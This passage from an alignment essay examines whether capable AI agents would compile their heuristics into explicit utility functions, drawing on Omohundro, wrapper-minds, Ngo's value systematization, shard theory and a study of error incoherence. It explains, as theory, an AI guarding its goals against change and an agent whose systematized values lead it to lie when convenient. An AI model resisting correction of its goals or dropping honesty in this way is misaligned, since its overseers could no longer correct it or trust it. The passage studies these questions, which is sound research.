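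If the theory is right, a reconstructed function would have less effect, good or bad, on a person than on Ruthenis's planner. The woman looking for a flat would still browse the usual websites and ask her friends, whatever formula she had written down, so she would probably never come across the factory. These habits would protect her from the formula's mistakes unless she gave the formula to a program that searched every building in the country.

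## Whether an agent would replace its heuristics with an explicit utility function

An agent that could write its values down as a utility function might still use its heuristics to make decisions. But some alignment researchers expect a more capable agent to use the function instead, because it would judge, by its own values, that it should.

### The case for adopting one

The argument has roughly this form:

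1. An agent run by many heuristics gets less of what it values than it would by pursuing one explicit utility function.
2. A capable agent can discover this and change how it makes decisions.
3. An agent that discovers a better way to get what it values will adopt it, if the gain exceeds the cost of changing.
4. Therefore, a capable agent will adopt an explicit utility function.

In his influential paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems able to improve themselves would want to be rational in the economist's sense, because a system whose choices fit no utility function wastes resources by its own standards. He also argued that a system with a utility function would protect that function from change, because a future version with different goals would do less to achieve its current ones.

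In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis supports the first premise by arguing that separate goals expose an agent to money pumps, slow it down and serve it badly in unfamiliar places. For example, a preference utilitarian, who wants everyone's preferences satisfied, could make moral judgements in an alien civilisation, but someone who had only absorbed the norms of one small culture would not know how to.

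These reasons support only a weaker conclusion. An agent with cyclic preferences can fix the cycle without changing its other habits. The delay arises only when a planner must read through a list of goals, and Ruthenis says that habits were good enough when they ran automatically. As for unfamiliar places, a commenter who favours shard theory replies that aims such as going home or making people happy already carry over to most environments. An agent can have dozens of such aims without combining them into a utility function.

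### Wrapper-minds

*wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022) discusses agents that direct all their abilities at one fixed goal. An earlier post, *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals*, describes their structure. Such an agent might have one routine for playing chess and another for working out what people think, and these routines explain why it does well at each task. A wrapper around them decides when to use each routine to achieve the goal, and nothing that happens inside the wrapper can change the goal.

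The post asks why anyone should expect capable agents to be built like this. Humans became far more capable than other apes without a wrapper. Their goals change over time, and they often welcome the change. A person can also plan across several domains without a single lifelong goal that directs all her planning. For example, she can win a chess tournament, use the prize money to rent a car and drive to the shop for milk.

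Omohundro's point about protecting a utility function explains why an agent would keep a fixed goal, but not how it would get one, so it doesn't answer whether an agent would replace its heuristics with a utility function. One reply to the post gives the usual illustration, in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people and refuses it because he doesn't want people to die.

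Rob Bensinger tries to fill this gap in an answer to *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals*. He imagines Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon and then wants very different things. Human Alice has a reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure. The two might also agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise, so that they stop undoing each other's work. Both would prefer stable goals, but they would disagree about whose goals those should be.

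Alice's problem is severe because her two selves compete for control of the same life. The teacher's classroom habits seldom interfere with her habits at home, so she would gain little by merging them. If two habits do conflict, a rule about which takes priority may be enough.

Ruthenis expects a strongly superintelligent agent to become a wrapper-mind anyway. By then it would find it easy to compile its values into a utility function, and if a fixed goal made it more effective, it would have no reason not to adopt one. It could adopt the function without rewriting its code, much as a person adopts a philosophy. This prediction is about an agent near the limit of ability, which reasons with little effort and is rarely mistaken about its own values, so it implies little about an agent that is still unsure what its habits are for.

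### Value systematization

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, describes a more gradual process in *Value systematization* (2023). An agent systematizes its values when it learns to represent them as examples or special cases of simpler, broader values. Ngo takes the pattern from the history of science, where physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists to explain most animal behaviour in terms of traits that increased fitness.

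His clearest moral example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about total welfare. This one value covers many of the old intuitions and gives answers in cases where those intuitions gave none. In less drastic cases, people extend their concern for those around them to strangers, or come to see their many objections to harming nature as parts of environmentalism. A child who wants to win games may grow into an adult who wants large achievements.

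Ngo thinks there is a tradeoff between simplicity and "conservatism", the wish to keep the values one already has. Utilitarians give simplicity far more weight than most people do, so they accept some conclusions that others reject. How much people value simplicity also varies by subject. For example, few feel any need to systematize their taste in food. Ngo suspects that AIs will systematize their values less than people do, because a large network has more capacity and data than a brain, so it has less need to simplify.

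Systematization starts with values that the agent already represents, whereas value compilation starts with heuristics that the agent doesn't understand. Systematization can also stop without producing a rule for every trade-off between the agent's values. Ngo thinks that training could systematize values by favouring simple solutions, so the process wouldn't require a planner that studies itself. Training could also make values more specific, which Ngo calls value concretization. For example, an AI that valued acquiring resources might come to value only money if it were then trained only where money was the sole resource.

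Systematization can leave an agent with less of something it used to value. Ngo imagines someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only as a means, and starts lying whenever it is useful. He therefore doubts that an AI's good values would be safe just because they were among its strongest influences. Other values could combine under a broader one and leave the good values with almost no power.

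Ruthenis objected in the comments that an agent has no reason to replace its values with a summary of them. Ngo used an example from biology to defend his view that specific values are often too vague to keep. Before Darwin, people noticed that organisms seemed well suited to their environments, but they mixed this idea up with their theology. Darwin's readers found a broader concept and also realised that the old one hadn't quite made sense. Ruthenis replied that if someone wants a particular gear to turn once a minute, learning what the gear does in the larger machine gives her no reason to want a different speed.

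The wish about the gear's speed is precise, so an agent can keep it however much it learns about the machine. The teacher's wish to treat pupils fairly is vague, so she will have to decide what it means when a difficult case arises, but she can do that without adopting a broader principle. Another commenter compares moral judgement to expertise in chess, where players' rules become more specific and gain more exceptions as they learn.

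The urge to systematize may also be partly cultural. The same commenter cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that even in the West, mainly educated people try to justify all of morality in terms of harm. If that is right, human examples are weak evidence that every intelligent agent would systematize its values. A language model might still learn the habit from what educated people write.

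### Values that limit the change

Quintin Pope, in another answer to *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals*, expects an agent's existing values to control any change to them. Suppose someone who believes in being kind and not stealing or killing has to choose a charity. Her existing values give her little guidance, so she considers classical utilitarianism, which can rank the charities. But utilitarianism also has implications for stealing and killing, where her existing values already guide her and would lose influence if she adopted it.

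Pope expects her to search for cases in which utilitarianism conflicts with what she already values. Each time she finds one, she can modify utilitarianism, restrict where it applies or reject it. She may end up with a milder version, such as rule utilitarianism, which judges actions by rules that have good results overall. On this account, she adopts a new value to support her existing ones, and only to the extent that it is compatible with them.

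Pope nevertheless expects some of the coherence that Ruthenis predicts. He thinks that if a mind's values could bargain intelligently, they would settle on a policy that couldn't be changed to serve one value better without serving another worse. The mind would then act as if it had a utility function. No one would have to write the function down or give it authority over the values that produced it.

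Not every heuristic can affect the bargaining. Ruthenis gives the example of a taste for crisps, which is too simple to influence how a person reflects. A stronger concern for health might lead the person to try to get rid of the taste, but a general wish to enjoy things could protect it. Some values also rule out a particular kind of generalising. For example, people wouldn't kill someone they love and replace him with a "better" person, however well the replacement fitted a description of what they loved.

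Ruthenis doubts that designers could reliably give an AI a similar protection for humanity. He thinks they would need so much control over its mind that they could align it directly. Later in the comments, he is more hopeful about stopping value compilation partway, as deontologists seem to do. Any such protection might work less well in an AI whose weights no longer change. People's habits keep adapting, so they can come to respond to new ideas that threaten them. A fixed heuristic might not react to a harmful plan described in concepts that didn't exist during training.

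### Fast heuristics under an explicit goal

Heuristics are fast, which matters in a fight or when a pupil is about to cry. Ruthenis says agents that kept only slow deliberation would not live long. He thinks the practical design for an advanced mind probably combines heuristics suited to the agent's immediate surroundings with an explicit goal that governs them. The heuristics would handle routine decisions, and a planner would use the goal for long-term plans and unfamiliar situations.

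He argues that this design would do at least as well as heuristics alone, given some time to prepare. An agent that knew its goal could work out which habits would serve that goal in a new setting and then train itself in them. The teacher who moves online could practise checking the chat window every few minutes until she no longer had to think about it. Ngo similarly points out that utilitarians choose intermediate goals and pursue those by default instead of calculating the effects of every action, so one calculation can guide many decisions.

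Ruthenis expects training to produce this mixture only when the environment varies enough. An AI rewarded for making people happy in a single society could do well by learning that society's manners, but an AI that was repeatedly moved to societies with different manners would benefit from working out what manners are for. Researchers could test this prediction by training some agents in one society and others in many, then placing them all in a new one, although an agent could also succeed there because it had learned a wide enough range of habits.

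In the mixed design, heuristics still choose most actions, so the explicit goal matters mainly when it conflicts with them. The agent also needs a quick way to notice when to consult the goal, which is presumably another heuristic. If nothing about a bad lesson prompts the teacher to stop and think, even a perfectly accurate utility function can't help her improve it.

### Whether present values would endorse the switch

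An agent deciding whether to adopt a utility function has to judge the change by its current values. Suppose the teacher expects her habits to produce a school year worth 60 points. A year of following the right utility function would be worth 75, and a year of following a wrong one would be worth 0. If she can't go back, she should switch only if the chance that her function is right is at least 60/75, or 80 per cent.

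Now suppose she can try the function for the first of ten months and return to her habits if it is wrong. The worst case is then a year worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 60 = 54 points. If *q* is the chance that the function is right, switching is worthwhile when

75q + 54(1 − q) ≥ 60

which requires *q* to be only about 29 per cent. The teacher's present values may therefore endorse a trial long before they would endorse a permanent change. A wrapper-mind doesn't allow for a trial, because nothing it learns can change its goal.

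The calculation assumes that she can score whole years, which is part of what she was trying to work out. It also assumes that she would notice a mistake. If her function counts how many pupils speak, a bad month could score well. Her only warning might be the unease she feels, out of old habit, when a pupil speaks but looks miserable. She would lose that warning if she had trained herself to dismiss feelings that conflicted with the function. Ruthenis's camper similarly dismisses her alarm in a forest she believes is safe.

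An agent can also make its values explicit enough for a planner to use while still letting evidence change them. One reply in the discussion of fixed goals describes an AI that keeps a range of possible utilities for each action. It might be 95 per cent sure that fetching someone a coffee is slightly good, but see a 5 per cent chance that it has misunderstood people so badly that this would be a catastrophe. It would then look for a safe way to find out more before acting.

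Even an accurate description of a value may leave something out. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that a human value isn't a single concept, plan or piece of brain matter. Someone who sees an old friend might feel a warmth that quickly fades because nothing draws her back into what they used to do together. Writing in her utility function that the friendship matters wouldn't restore the habits that made it a friendship. The post allows that a more coherent mind might keep its values separate from the rest of its thinking, so this loss may be greater for people than for some AIs.

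### The maze-solving network

In 2023, Turner and collaborators looked for shards in a small network that moves through mazes to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and the network learned to reach it almost every time. In test mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it got the cheese 69 per cent of the time. It seemed attracted both to the corner and to any cheese nearby. Networks trained with the cheese in a larger region behaved similarly, and even one trained on a region of 15 by 15 squares sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese. The researchers could redirect the original network by altering internal activity that tracked the cheese.

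Turner took these results to support shard theory, since the network seemed to have several influences whose strength depended on the situation. A critic thought the network was too weak to be a good test, and expected DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that builds a world model, to behave more like an agent that simply maximises reward. The critic offered to bet at even odds that a version of DreamerV3 would get the cheese more than 90 per cent of the time in the test mazes, and saw a 20 per cent chance that it would do so more than 99 per cent of the time. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by a rate above 90 per cent and very surprised by one above 99 per cent.

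Turner was willing to bet that even for a system as capable as GPT-4, a description in terms of shards would predict behaviour better than a description of the system as pursuing consequences. The critic expected the second kind of description to become the better predictor at or below human-level ability.

A near-perfect score in the mazes would not have shown that DreamerV3 had an explicit utility function, because a network with a strong enough attraction to cheese would get the same score. Similarly, the corridor robot with a table made the same moves as the robot with a planner. The experiment also can't show whether an agent would replace its heuristics, because the maze network could not examine them.

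### Whether more capable models act more coherently

If capable agents tend to organise themselves around one goal, their mistakes should become more consistent as they improve. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times. They divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. The score is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors come entirely from inconsistency.

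Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors were less consistent on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks usually need more reasoning, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, although their average scores were similar.

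Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although that trend was noisy. The researchers also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but these rankings measure people's impressions.

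The effect of size needs careful reading, because a better model can score as less coherent simply by succeeding more often. Suppose a repair has to pass a single test, and each attempt counts as 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails:

| Pass rate | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |

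With one test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. With many tests, the two can differ, because a model that always passes half of them and always fails the rest has an error-incoherence of 0. The relation also doesn't apply to the multiple-choice questions, for which the researchers used a different measure of error. Nor can it easily explain the difference between long and short attempts, because their scores were similar. The finding about length is therefore better evidence than the finding about size.

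Neither finding contradicts the evidence that larger models' stated preferences fit a utility function better, because one kind of study measures consistency across attempts and the other measures fit to a utility function. An agent that tosses a coin between two options it values equally may choose differently each time, even though a utility function describes its preferences. The teacher could repeat the same cyclic choices between lesson plans on every attempt, but no utility function would fit them.

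In a further experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks came closer to that point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably through a long series of steps. If the same holds for other agents, an agent that had written down the right utility function might still pursue it erratically.

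The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they think their tasks had well-specified objectives, and they worry that consistent errors would dominate if designers trained a capable model on a badly specified objective. All the models they compared date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a long task unless something corrects it. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world can't usually repeat an action and take the average, but it might correct itself by checking each step against an explicit goal. This would give it a practical reason to adopt a utility function, though the study didn't test such an agent.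 The check would help only if the function were right, since correcting towards a wrong one would make the agent repeat the same mistake more reliably.
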